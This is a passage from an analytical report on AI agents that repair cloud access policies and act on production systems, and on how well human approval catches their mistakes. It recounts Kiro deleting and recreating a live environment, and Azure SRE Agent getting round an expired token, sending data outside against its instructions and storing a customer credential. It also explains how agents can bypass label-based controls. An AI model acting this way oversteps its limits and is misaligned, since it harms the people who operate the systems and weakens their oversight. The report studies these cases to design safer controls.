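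The low scores for single attempts partly reflect the test's design. The general instruction didn't tell the model which weakness to fix. Models working from the correct rule may have repaired only the resource they were pointed to, while Chauhan's check failed the whole file if any other resource broke the same rule. Feedback still made more difference than the choice of model. Llama 4 Maverick with feedback outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 without it, at about a twelfth of the cost per verified repair. Feedback occasionally made the result worse. With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to repair three files that it had repaired in a single attempt without it.

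Missing encryption was the easiest weakness to fix, with 97% of repairs verified after feedback, because the fix is usually one added line. For over-broad access, the figure was 71%, based on only eight files. The encryption score doesn't measure the main danger of such changes. A repair that switches a shared bucket to a new key could pass all three checks and still cut off a partner, because the scanner reads a single file, which doesn't show who needs to decrypt the data.

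One of Chauhan's examples has the same gap. The file defined a machine with an unencrypted disk, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by removing the machine's public internet address. The check rejected this repair because the disk was still unencrypted, and the model got it right on its second attempt. If the model had both encrypted the disk and removed the address, the repair could have passed, and anyone who reached the machine through that address would have lost their connection.

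### A second model as reviewer

A second model could check things that a scanner can't, such as whether a change would interrupt a service. In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) use models this way to secure Linux machines. That task differs from managing cloud access, but the approval process could work for both.

In SHIELDS, one agent proposes a fix for a weakness and two others review it. One reviewer assesses the quality of the fix, and the other assesses its effect on the whole system, including service disruption. The fix runs only if both approve. A scanner then checks whether the weakness is gone. If it isn't, or if a reviewer rejected the fix, the first agent tries again with that feedback, up to three times. A fixed rule excludes changes to disk partitions and file systems from this process, because a mistake could destroy data or stop the machine from starting. The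 exclusion therefore doesn't depend on a model's assessment of the risk.

The best configuration fixed 73% of the scanner's findings. Hamara and colleagues don't report how many harmful fixes the reviewers stopped or how many good ones they rejected. They acknowledge that poorly worded instructions can make a reviewer too strict or too lenient. The final scan doesn't measure these errors because it checks only for the weakness.

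A reviewer can have high overall accuracy and still miss many errors. Suppose the first model makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A reviewer that approves all the good proposals and catches five of the bad ones is right 95% of the time. But the earlier test of when review is worthwhile uses *c*, the chance of noticing an error, which is only 50% here. In SHIELDS, the same model filled every role in each run, which could lower *c*, because a model that gets a setting wrong when writing a fix may well make the same mistake when reviewing one.

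Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a policy from a software project's code, comments and documentation. A model from another family uses the same material to write test requests with expected results. Software runs the tests, and a developer can look at each request whose result differs from the expected one.

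Across 228 projects, agreement ranged from 98% to nearly 100% for OpenFGA, a policy language in which most test decisions depended on one condition or none. It was 82% to 87% for Cedar and 76% to 80% for Rego, where decisions often depended on six conditions or more. Two people checked a sample of 390 tests and judged 92% to 97% of them correct, depending on the language, so some disagreements came from bad tests. For Cedar, one model's tests exercised only 56% to 70% of the rules in a policy. Mostofa and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't prove a policy correct, because both models work from the same evidence, and an outdated comment could cause the same error in both.

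Models are also a poor substitute for a solver on questions that a solver can answer. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) showed reasoning models AWS policies and asked whether each of 20 requests would succeed. The models were right 59% to 68% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, since half of the requests should have succeeded. Newer models may do better, but CloudFix's solver gave exact answers in about a quarter of a second per repair, with 10 requests per policy. A second model is more useful for questions that depend on context, such as whether the archive has another user.

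### Copying live changes into the definition files

The next deployment can still undo a good repair if nobody copies it into the definition files. Yang and colleagues built NSync, a drift-repair agent, to do this copying.

NSync starts with the provider's logs. It discards calls that only read information, and a model labels the others by what they did, such as creating, deleting or updating a resource. NSync also removes changes that cancel out, such as the creation and later deletion of a temporary server. The agent then edits the files, using a read-only report of which resources still differ. On one test project, removing this report cut the share of cases solved within three attempts from 98% to 60%. The general-purpose agent in the comparison sometimes chose to fix a difference by applying the old files, which would have undone the engineer's change.

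Yang and colleagues counted an edit as correct if Terraform found no remaining difference between the files and the live cloud. This test shows that the files match the cloud, but not that the live settings are right. They designed NSync on the assumption that every live change should stay, and left telling wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work.

For access rights, this assumption can be dangerous. For example, an engineer might give a colleague administrator rights during an emergency and forget to remove them. The next deployment might ordinarily take those rights away, but NSync makes them part of the official files, so every later deployment preserves them. The same could happen to access that an attacker had granted. But if security software has removed a dangerous permission, copying the change into the files stops the next deployment from restoring it.

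The logs record which identity made a change and when, but usually not why, so someone who knows the reason should approve any edit that would make broader access permanent. NSync could copy a change without further review if it only narrows access and somebody has already approved the removal.

### What is left for the reviewer

Showing the reviewer how access would change is more useful than having them read the policy line by line, which repeats the solver's work. If *P* is the old policy and *P*′ the new one, the newly allowed requests are *L*(*P*′) \ *L*(*P*), and the newly denied requests are *L*(*P*) \ *L*(*P*′). A solver can determine whether either set is empty, and other software can describe the contents. For the two bad repairs of the finance policy, the reviewer would see the following.

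| Version | Newly allowed | Newly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Round two | Reading everything in *disputed*; writing to *reports* | Writing and deleting in *open* and *archive* |
| Round three | Reading *disputed/summary.pdf*; writing to *reports* | Writing and deleting in *open* and *archive*; reading *archive* |

Both mistakes are now visible, although neither appeared in the test results. The reviewer might also notice that the role can no longer upload new invoices, a restriction the owner never requested.

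Real policies produce longer descriptions, often as patterns that are hard to read. PolicySummarizer, a tool from a 2025 study by Vatsa and colleagues, derives an exact pattern and has a language model simplify it. In their user study, people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93% with its summaries. The tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one and rejects it if the match falls below a threshold the user sets. A version that passes can still be slightly wrong, so the reviewer should also see the exact pattern when the data is sensitive.

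The reviewer still has to find out what is missing from the lists or boundaries. For the finance role, that means asking who uses the archive and whether the disputed folder has to stay closed. Reviewers can reuse some of this work. AutoCedar records which sentence of the description each condition came from, so when a reviewer corrects a sentence, only the conditions that depend on it need approval again. If a later repair stays within boundaries the owner has approved, software could apply it without another review. This is safe only while the boundaries are up to date, so the owner should check them whenever a team or program starts using the data.

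## Microsoft's access policy agent and how well people judge its proposals

A reviewer who approves a model's changes has to notice what the model got wrong or left out. In 2025, three Microsoft employees ran the first randomized trial of an AI agent that helps administrators manage sign-in rules in Entra ID, the login service involved in the April 2025 lockouts. The trial shows how much the agent helped, but provides less evidence about how well people catch its mistakes.

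### Rules for signing in

Entra customers control logins with *conditional access* policies. Redmond (2026) explains in *Conditional Access Policy Plans Launch into Preview* that these policies evaluate each connection using signals such as the user's identity, device, location and risk level. Entra then allows the login, blocks it or requires a further step, most often a second login check called *multifactor authentication* (MFA).

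Entra applies every policy that matches a login. If one policy requires MFA and another requires a company-managed laptop, the user needs both. A policy that blocks access overrides the rest, as a Deny statement does in AWS. An administrator who wants an exception has to write it into each policy that would otherwise apply.

Fernando (2026), in *Conditional Access Gaps and the App Back Door, with Brandon Colley*, interviews a consultant who has reviewed more than a thousand conditional access policies and keeps finding the same few mistakes. Some administrators misread the policies as firewall rules that can "allow" a connection. Others rely on a list of device types that looks complete but isn't, or keep an MFA exemption for the office that made sense years ago.

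Redmond describes companies that start with a handful of policies and add more for each new application or group of users, until many of the policies repeat the same conditions and exclusions. A gap between policies can let in a thief who has only a password. Companies usually exempt a few emergency accounts, because a policy that is too strict can lock out everyone, including the administrators who could fix it.

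### What the agent looks for

The Conditional Access Optimization Agent runs once a day. Microsoft says it looks for users and applications added in the past 24 hours that no suitable policy covers, checking up to 300 users and 150 applications per run. It also compares the company's policies with a baseline built on *Zero Trust*, the principle of checking every request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

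The agent may suggest extending MFA to users who aren't yet required to use it, or blocking *legacy authentication*, older login methods that can't support a second factor. It proposes merging two policies if they differ in no more than two conditions or controls. It also flags policies with unusually many exceptions, which may leave gaps, and policies with none, which may cause a lockout.

Some gaps are deliberate. For example, a company may have good reasons to treat guest accounts differently. Customers can tell the agent about such cases in plain language or upload files describing how the company works. But an exception that nobody has recorded looks like an oversight, which was also the problem with the Azure job that closed storage accounts in February 2026.

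### What it may do without approval

When Microsoft made the agent generally available in 2025, it said the agent automatically created new policies in report-only mode. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* now describes the opposite default, under which the agent can't create even a report-only policy unless the customer allows it. Microsoft doesn't say there whether the new default applies to existing customers, so they should check the setting.

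| Action | Can the agent do it without an administrator's approval? |
|---|---|
| Scan policies and make suggestions | Yes |
| Create a policy in report-only mode | Only if the customer has turned this on |
| Turn a policy on | No |
| Change an existing policy | No |
| Move a rollout to its next phase | No |
| Stop a rollout that blocks too many logins | Yes |

The agent's permissions broadly match these rules. Its identity has ten permissions to read data and one to create conditional access policies, apparently only in report-only mode.

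Customers can also approve changes outside Entra, in ServiceNow, a system for tracking work requests. They can have the agent open a change request there for each suggestion, listing the affected users and its reasons. Once someone approves the request, the agent can make the change automatically. An approver used to colleagues planning and carrying out approved work might not realize that no further human step follows.

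Microsoft's newer Identity Risk Reduction Agent, released as a preview in November 2026, is also designed cautiously. Microsoft (2026) says that the agent recommends policies for users exposed to attacks, and that a policy closing a gap in those users' protection starts in report-only mode after an administrator approves it. The agent does not change policies that the customer wrote.

Microsoft also argues for speed. In announcing the product that runs this agent, it compares a phishing campaign that took about 14 days with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 (Microsoft, 2026). A reviewer would probably be too late to stop an attack that fast, but so would an agent that scans once a day. The policy has to be in place before the attack, and if a gap in the policies has been open for months, another day for review usually adds little risk.

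### Report-only mode in practice

Suppose a company wants to require MFA for everyone. In report-only mode, Entra evaluates the policy at each login and records the result, but doesn't ask the user for a second factor. One possible result is "user action required", meaning the user would have had to do something to get in.

This result doesn't show whether the user could have completed MFA. An employee with a working phone and one who never registered a phone may both appear as "user action required". A reviewer who sees 400 such results knows that 400 logins would have prompted for MFA, but not how many would have failed. To find out, the company would have to compare the list with its records of who has registered a second factor.

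Administrators can also see a summary of a policy's effect over the past day, week or month. According to Microsoft, the summary covers *interactive* sign-ins, in which a person takes part, and links to a sample of them. It probably won't show an outside auditor who logs in once a year or a program that logs in by itself, such as the yearly invoice job from the earlier example.

Report-only mode can also disrupt users. Directions on Microsoft (2025) warns that Apple and Android devices can get stuck in an endless loop of prompts in this mode, and advises administrators to exclude these devices. This avoids the prompts, but administrators then learn nothing about those devices from the trial.

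### A rollout in five phases

After a trial in report-only mode, the agent can plan a gradual rollout. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how the agent sorts the company's groups into five phases, starting with small groups where a mistake would do the least harm. The agent takes into account each group's size, how often its members log in, and how often earlier policies blocked them. An administrator can edit the plan before accepting it.

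The agent then creates a copy of the policy that applies only to the first groups. The original stays in report-only mode for everyone and keeps collecting data. At each step, an administrator decides whether to add the next groups, go back a phase or finish early. If more than 10% of logins fail, the agent stops the rollout and returns the active policy to report-only mode without waiting for a person.

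This division of work is sensible because the software can quickly undo a disruptive change, while a person decides whether to extend it. But the 10% limit can miss serious harm to a small group. In the following invented rollout, the policy requires a company-managed device. Warehouse staff account for 150 logins a day, all from shared tablets that fail the check.

| Phase | Groups added | Daily logins under the policy | Logins blocked | Share blocked |
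|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IT test group | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Marketing | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Engineering | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 4 | Sales, finance and the warehouse | 3,000 | 160 | 5.3% |
| 5 | Everyone else | 5,000 | 180 | 3.6% |

In phase 4, the policy blocks the entire warehouse, but the overall failure rate stays well below 10%. This assumes the agent measures failures across everyone the policy covers, as Microsoft's description suggests. If the administrator had added the warehouse alone in phase 2, the policy would have blocked 150 of 200 logins, or 75%, and the agent would have stopped the rollout.

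Putting risky groups last protects them from early mistakes, but by then so many other logins succeed that the overall average can hide login problems in those groups. A separate limit for each group would help. The agent would also need to distinguish wrongly blocked employees from correctly blocked attackers, since a working policy could push a company under attack past the 10% limit.

### The trial

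Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 administrators through the freelance marketplace Upwork. About 80% reported more than three years' experience in identity management. The researchers randomly assigned 79 to work with the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measured what the agent added to those tools.

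Everyone worked on the same four tasks in a simulated small organization, with made-up users, groups and policies in a real copy of Entra. They could view the settings but not change them, and they entered their answers in a survey. The table shows the average scores. The maximum for each task is 1.

| Task | Without the agent | With the agent | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 | Half a point for each correct policy |
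| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | F1 score |
| Plan a rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | A language model graded the plan |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 1 for the right policy and at least half the right users, otherwise 0 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 | Out of 4 |

The total score rose by 48%, from 45% of the available points to about 67%. All four differences were statistically significant. The groups differed somewhat in experience, but this had a measurable effect only on accuracy in the merging task. After adjusting for experience, Bono and colleagues estimated that accuracy on that task rose by 51%, compared with 36% from the raw averages.

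#### The F1 score

For the baseline task, the administrators received a complete list of recommended policies and had to say which ones the organization lacked. A person could score well on one measure by naming everything, or on another by naming only the most obvious gap. The F1 score penalizes both. If *TP* is the number of missing policies correctly named, *FP* the number wrongly named and *FN* the number overlooked, then

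F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Suppose the organization lacks seven policies and an administrator names six. If only one of the six is missing, then *TP* = 1, *FP* = 5 and *FN* = 6, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. If three are missing, F1 is 6/13, or 0.46. These scores match the two groups' averages, although individual scores probably varied a great deal. The agent tripled the average score, but in this example, an assisted administrator with that score would still have overlooked four of the seven missing policies and named three that weren't missing.

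#### How much time the agent saved

The unassisted group took about 62 minutes in total and the assisted group about 40, a reduction of 35%. The 43% that Microsoft advertises is the saving at equal accuracy. The researchers calculated it by estimating how long unassisted administrators would have needed to match the assisted group's scores. The published figures imply an estimate of about 71 minutes.

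The same calculation gives a strange result for the baseline task. The unassisted group spent 4.5 minutes, and the reported saving of 31% implies they would have needed only about 20 more seconds to triple their score. It seems more likely that many of them couldn't have reached that score in any reasonable time. The agent clearly saved time, but the adjusted percentage depends on an estimate that is least reliable for the hardest task.

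### What the trial leaves open

All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Microsoft promoted the results at its Ignite conference, including an "incredible 204% improvement" on missing baselines, but did not give the underlying scores of 0.15 and 0.46 alongside that figure. The random assignment and published scores make the trial much stronger evidence than a typical vendor survey, but an independent team might have chosen different tasks.

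For example, the instructions for grading rollout plans reward those that start with small, low-risk groups and expand with each phase, which is how the agent plans a rollout. Phased rollouts are good practice, but this grading favors people who copy the agent. The paper also gives two versions of the scoring, one that assigns 5% of the points to safety and rollback and one that doesn't list them as a separate category.

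A larger gap is that Bono and colleagues don't report how the agent would have scored alone. Without that figure, the trial can't show whether people corrected its mistakes or added new ones. Suppose each assisted administrator either copied the agent's list of missing policies or did no better than the unassisted average of 0.15. If *q* is the share who copied and *a* is the agent's own score, the group's average is

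*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × 0.15.

An average of 0.46 could arise in at least three ways, and the company's decision about human review would be different for each. The agent may have been perfect but copied by 36% of administrators, in which case most of them ignored advice that would have given them full marks. The agent may have scored 0.46 and been copied by everyone, in which case the administrators' review changed nothing. Or the agent may have scored 0.30 and the administrators improved its answers.

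Bono and colleagues say they graded the merging task with the same method they use to evaluate the agent in live operation, so Microsoft could probably have graded the agent's own answer too with little extra work.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure overreliance on the agent. That would have required giving some administrators deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many they accepted. The trial also had administrators write their own answers, with the agent's suggestions available, instead of approving or rejecting changes. Writing an answer probably takes more thought than clicking a button.

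The incentives also differed from those at work. Participants earned $15 for showing up, plus between $35 and $85 depending on their combined speed and accuracy. A mistake would lock nobody out, so quickly copying a plausible suggestion was a reasonable strategy. An employee who has to answer for an outage might check more carefully. Company staff would also know things about their organization that a freelancer couldn't, such as which team still uses an old login method.

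### Why approval can become a formality

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Psychologists studied it in airplane cockpits long before language models. A person may follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it. An administrator who checks each item on the agent's list of missing policies, but never asks whether the list is complete, makes the second kind of mistake.

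*Approval fatigue* sets in when people receive so many requests, nearly all harmless, that they stop examining them. Attackers exploit it by triggering repeated MFA prompts until a tired user accepts one. An administrator reviewing an agent's proposals could also start approving them without examining them.

For the average customer, the number of proposals from this agent alone looks manageable. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that the agent found an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take less than nine hours a month. Large companies may have many more gaps, and administrators may also receive requests from several other systems.

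Microsoft also said that 73% of customers using the agent had made "meaningful improvements" to their security, but did not say what share of proposals they accepted. An acceptance rate would reveal little about how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 proposals, five of them wrong, and each accepts 95. One rejects exactly the five wrong proposals. The other rejects five at random and catches 0.25 errors on average, so only the first provides useful protection. A study of approval needs to measure *c*, the chance that a reviewer notices when a change is wrong.

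#### What the reviewer sees

The approval screen's design may encourage quick acceptance. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, lists the options administrators had for a new policy in January 2026. They could click "Turn on policy" directly, but had to open a menu attached to that button to mark the suggestion as reviewed without applying it or to hide it for 14 days. None of the listed options let them reject the suggestion and record a reason, which would have helped the next reviewer.

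The agent can also rank its own suggestions, which Microsoft recommends "so you don't have to review the full list". This saves time if the ranking is good, but if a reviewer starts at the top and stops when time runs out, the agent's ranking determines which proposals a person reviews.

The agent's suggestions may draw on alerts from Defender, Microsoft's threat detection service. *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026) states that administrators without the right role can't open those alerts but can still act on the suggestions. They see only a summary of the threat, so they can't easily tell whether the agent has misjudged it.

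#### When a careless review stops paying

The earlier test of when review is worthwhile shows how much inattention a company can afford. In the finance example, suppose the reviewer examines only a share *s* of the proposals and approves the rest unread. The expected loss prevented falls from $500 to $500 × *s* per proposal. The cost of the reviewer's time also falls, to $100 × *s*, but every proposal still waits in the queue, at an expected cost of $50. Review pays only if

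$500 × *s* > $100 × *s* + $50,

so *s* has to be above 12.5%. A reviewer who examines fewer than one proposal in eight leaves the company worse off than if it had no approval gate, even though the records show that a person approved every change. The records could also make managers less likely to invest in other safeguards.

### What surveys say about oversight

Many organizations are already removing approval steps. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers published in October 2026. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment (the systems a business runs on) without anyone checking its work.

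The survey probably came from Illumio, since an Illumio executive, Raghu Nandakumara, provides the article's expert commentary. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access.

The 70% covers any action that no longer needs approval, which could be as minor as closing a duplicate alert. Darktrace, another security company, asked about the overall level of autonomy in security operations. Only 14% of respondents let AI act independently, while 70% let it act with human approval. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a company can require approval for most actions and have dropped that requirement for a few. Neither survey measures how carefully people review the actions they approve.

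Audit trails don't yet make up for missing approvals. In Zorz's report, 84% of respondents claimed they could see what AI systems access, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

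Microsoft's agent can cause this confusion because its actions appear in the log under the identity that enabled it. In older installations, that could be an administrator's own account, so an investigator might attribute the agent's work to that person. New installations give the agent its own identity by default, and existing customers can switch to one. The log can then distinguish the agent's actions from a person's, but it still can't show whether the person who clicked "Turn on policy" read the details.

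### Designing a better review

Despite these weaknesses, better information can help reviewers a great deal, as Vatsa and colleagues found with their policy summaries. For a sign-in policy, the approver could see who would be blocked, who has no second factor registered and which groups have too little recent activity to judge. An approver who can't open the underlying alerts could pass the decision to a colleague who can.

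A company can also measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test whether screeners notice them. A company could similarly include an occasional proposal with a known mistake, such as a policy that would lock out the emergency accounts, and make sure that approving it has no effect. The share of these planted mistakes that reviewers reject estimates *c*.

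The estimate needs a fair number of tests. If reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 50%, give or take about 18 percentage points. A company that received 26 proposals a month and planted three errors among them would need ten months to plant 30. Large companies could reach 30 faster by combining results across teams. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real ones, since reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle omissions.

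Reviewers could avoid being influenced by the agent if they worked out their own answers first, but the trial suggests that this would be a poor use of time for some tasks. Unassisted administrators scored only 0.15 on finding missing baselines, so their own lists would rarely reveal errors in the agent's much better one. A company employee can add more by providing information that isn't in the settings, such as whether an exception is deliberate or which workers share a tablet.

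More careful review also uses up some of the time the agent saves. The assisted group finished about 21 minutes sooner across the four tasks, and five extra minutes of checking per task would take 20 of them. For many companies, more accurate policies would still justify using the agent. But a company that also wants to save time can't examine every proposal closely, and giving each one only a brief review would bring back the quick, careless approvals it was trying to avoid.

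## Agents with production permissions at Amazon and Microsoft

Microsoft's access policy agent proposes sign-in rules, but an administrator has to turn them on. Other agents change production systems directly. In December 2025, engineers at AWS let a coding agent do this, and a service went down in one region. The Financial Times and Amazon, which owns AWS, disagree about the cause. Microsoft has given similar powers to an agent that repairs faults in Azure. In August 2026, two Microsoft engineers described the agent's mistakes and how they now limit it.

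### Two accounts of one outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. It turns written requests into code and can run commands. AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS.

On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the story, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the cloud setup it was working on. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that agents had played a part in at least two production outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The other outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool.

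Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, in which the company blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | A cost management service in mainland China | Cost Explorer in one of two mainland China regions | Yes |
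| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | No |
| AI involvement | Kiro made the changes | AI tools were involved by coincidence | Only that AI was involved |
| The damaging step | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | The rebuttal doesn't mention it | Unclear |
| Permissions | Kiro had its operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve | The engineer had broader permissions than expected | Largely |
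| Cause | The agent's unsupervised action | Misconfigured access controls, not AI | No |
| A second outage | One involving Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS | No |

The two explanations of the cause can both be true. AWS would have refused the deletion if the role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less destructive plan. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) says a person could have caused the same outage, but suggests that an engineer would rarely delete and rebuild a system just to make a change. People do delete the wrong things, though, as Atlassian's engineers did when their script removed 883 customer sites.

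The disagreement about a second outage may also be smaller than it looks. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". That statement could be true even if an internal system failed, and an employee might call such a failure a production outage.

Fortune (2026) describes a similar dispute from March. CNBC and the Financial Times saw an internal Amazon document that at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one reason for a series of incidents. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the original wording was wrong.

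Amazon has also said it saw no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this requires the number of changes made by agents and by engineers, as well as the number of outages each caused. Suppose agents cause 2 outages in 1,000 changes, while engineers cause 50 in 100,000. The agents' outage rate per change is four times as high, even though the engineers caused 25 times as many outages. Amazon's statements include no such figures.

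### How an agent gets its operator's permissions

When an engineer logs in to AWS from a laptop, the login usually leaves temporary credentials there, and a coding agent running on the laptop can use them. If the agent sends a command to delete an environment, AWS carries it out as long as the policies for the engineer's role allow it. By default, this check doesn't distinguish a command the engineer typed from one the agent wrote.

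According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. The Verge reports that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but a human error had given the operator more access than expected.

In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't explain how the change avoided the sign-off. One likely explanation is that Amazon enforced the sign-off in the system that releases new code, while the engineer's role could also change production directly. An agent trying to complete a task may use any method that works, while an engineer who knows the rules would normally use the release system even when they could bypass it.

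AWS makes a similar point in its security advice. Developers often have broad permissions because their employer trusts them to recognize a production system and think before deleting it. An agent with the same permissions lacks that judgment and can make thousands of requests in seconds.

#### What a confirmation prompt adds

Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, but Kiro's documentation supports this only in part. *Security considerations*, which covers the command-line version, states that by default the agent can only read files without asking, and that users can switch off the confirmation prompts. *Autopilot* states that in the desktop editor, the agent can by default change files and run commands without approval at each step, though users can add rules that make it ask before certain kinds of action. Both pages date from mid-2026, so the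 defaults may have been different in December 2025. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't specify which version the engineers used.

Even if Kiro had asked, the question would have gone to the engineer running it, who had set the task and probably wanted it finished. A two-person rule exists to bring in somebody who doesn't share the first person's assumptions, and a prompt on the operator's own screen can't do this.

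#### Giving the agent less than its operator has

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own role. AWS lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a common mistake, partly because the audit trail then can't show whether the person or the agent acted.

A company that writes its own agent can also attach a *session policy*, a temporary limit on what a role may do during one task. If *R* is the role's policy and *S* the session policy, the agent can make only the requests in

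*L*(*R*) ∩ *L*(*S*),

where *L* again means the set of requests a policy allows. Suppose a role can read, change and delete both test and production systems, and the session policy allows reading anything but changing only test systems. The agent can then read everything and change the test systems, but it can't delete anything. If an administrator accidentally broadens *R*, the agent gains nothing, because *S* hasn't changed. A limit like this would have made the misconfigured role at Amazon much less dangerous.

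Developers who use a ready-made assistant such as Kiro can't add a session policy to each of its requests. AWS advises their employers to create narrow roles for agents and attach a *permission boundary*, which, like a session policy, limits what a role can do. This works only if developers configure the assistant to use the narrow role instead of their own.

AWS can also mark some requests as coming from an agent. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to tools. When a request passes through an MCP server that AWS runs, AWS adds a label that the caller can't fake. An administrator can then write a rule that denies deletions with this label, while people with the same role can still delete things. But an agent that can run shell commands can bypass the MCP server and contact AWS directly. Those requests have no label, so the rule doesn't block them.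 AWS acknowledges this gap and recommends relying on narrow permissions in such cases.

#### The new peer review

After the outage, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder argues that this is hard to reconcile with Amazon blaming user error. The new safeguards are weak evidence against Amazon's explanation, because companies often add a second check after a human mistake.

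Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the safeguard requires a colleague to review the specific command behind a change or only to approve an engineer's access to production. If Amazon reviews only access, an approved engineer could still start an agent that chooses to delete an environment.

A review of the change would probably have worked well here, because a request to delete a live production environment looks alarming. The reviewer's chance of noticing the error (*c* in the earlier test) would have been high. The approver of Azure's February 2026 job, by contrast, would have seen a harmless-looking summary.

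### What the outage shows about changing access

The outage shows that an agent can use any permission its operator holds, including one that the operator got by mistake and did not plan to use. It provides no direct evidence about how well agents manage access rules, because Kiro was doing a coding task. None of the accounts suggests that Kiro was fixing a security weakness, changed anyone's permissions or exposed data.

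The same problem could affect security work. Replacing a resource is sometimes the correct fix, as with an unencrypted AWS database. An agent told to encrypt the database could reasonably plan to delete and recreate it, which is safe only if the old database is kept until somebody has tested the new one.

Kiro's documentation warns that a request to "fix security issues" might lead the agent to change permissions in ways that expose sensitive data. Such a vague request leaves the agent to decide what counts as an issue and who should lose or gain access. An engineer who wants to restrict access to one bucket can avoid much of the risk by naming the bucket and giving the agent a role that can't access anything else.

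### Limiting the environment instead of the agent

Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer systems running. It reads alerts, logs and code to find the cause of a fault, and can then fix it. Microsoft published the August article by Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal after the agent had been in production for a year.

Several of the failures they describe involved credentials or data:

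- During an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- While investigating a fault, the agent found a credential in a customer's code. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in memory, along with a reminder not to use it.

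None of these cases involved an attacker. The agent's instructions prohibited sending data outside, but the network allowed it. Mehta and Agarwal conclude that a rule within the agent's reach is unreliable because the agent can inspect, change or bypass it.

Microsoft therefore split the system so that the language model plans in one place and the commands and code it writes run in a separate small virtual machine. Inside that machine, the agent can read files and start programs freely, but anything it sends out must pass through a *proxy*, a relay that blocks every destination not on an approved list. The proxy would now block the agent from sending a screenshot to the text-recognition service.

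#### Using a credential without holding it

The agent still has to prove its identity to services such as GitHub. When one of its tools asks for a credential, the tool gets a *handle*, a string that is useless outside the proxy, and attaches it to its request. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current step, that the request is going to the approved address and performs the approved operation, and that nobody has used the handle before. If every check passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and passes the request on.

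For example, a handle for uploading code to one project can't upload it to another, even though both are on GitHub. A list of approved addresses wouldn't be enough, because a thief could send stolen data to the same site the agent needs for its work.

This design prevents a repeat of the GitHub incident but not of the memorized credential, because a permitted command can still return a password as ordinary text in a log or settings file. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model, but it can remove only those it detects.

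Microsoft's documentation is also less clear than the article. Its security overview calls credential theft "structurally impossible". The overview says in one place that a separate service gives a short-lived token to the tool's process, and in another that the tool's code never handles tokens. If real tokens reach the process, malicious code running there might be able to copy one before it expires.

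#### Whose permissions the agent uses

According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has its own identity. Customers choose whether it can only read the resources they select or also change them. If they select no resources, it has no permissions.

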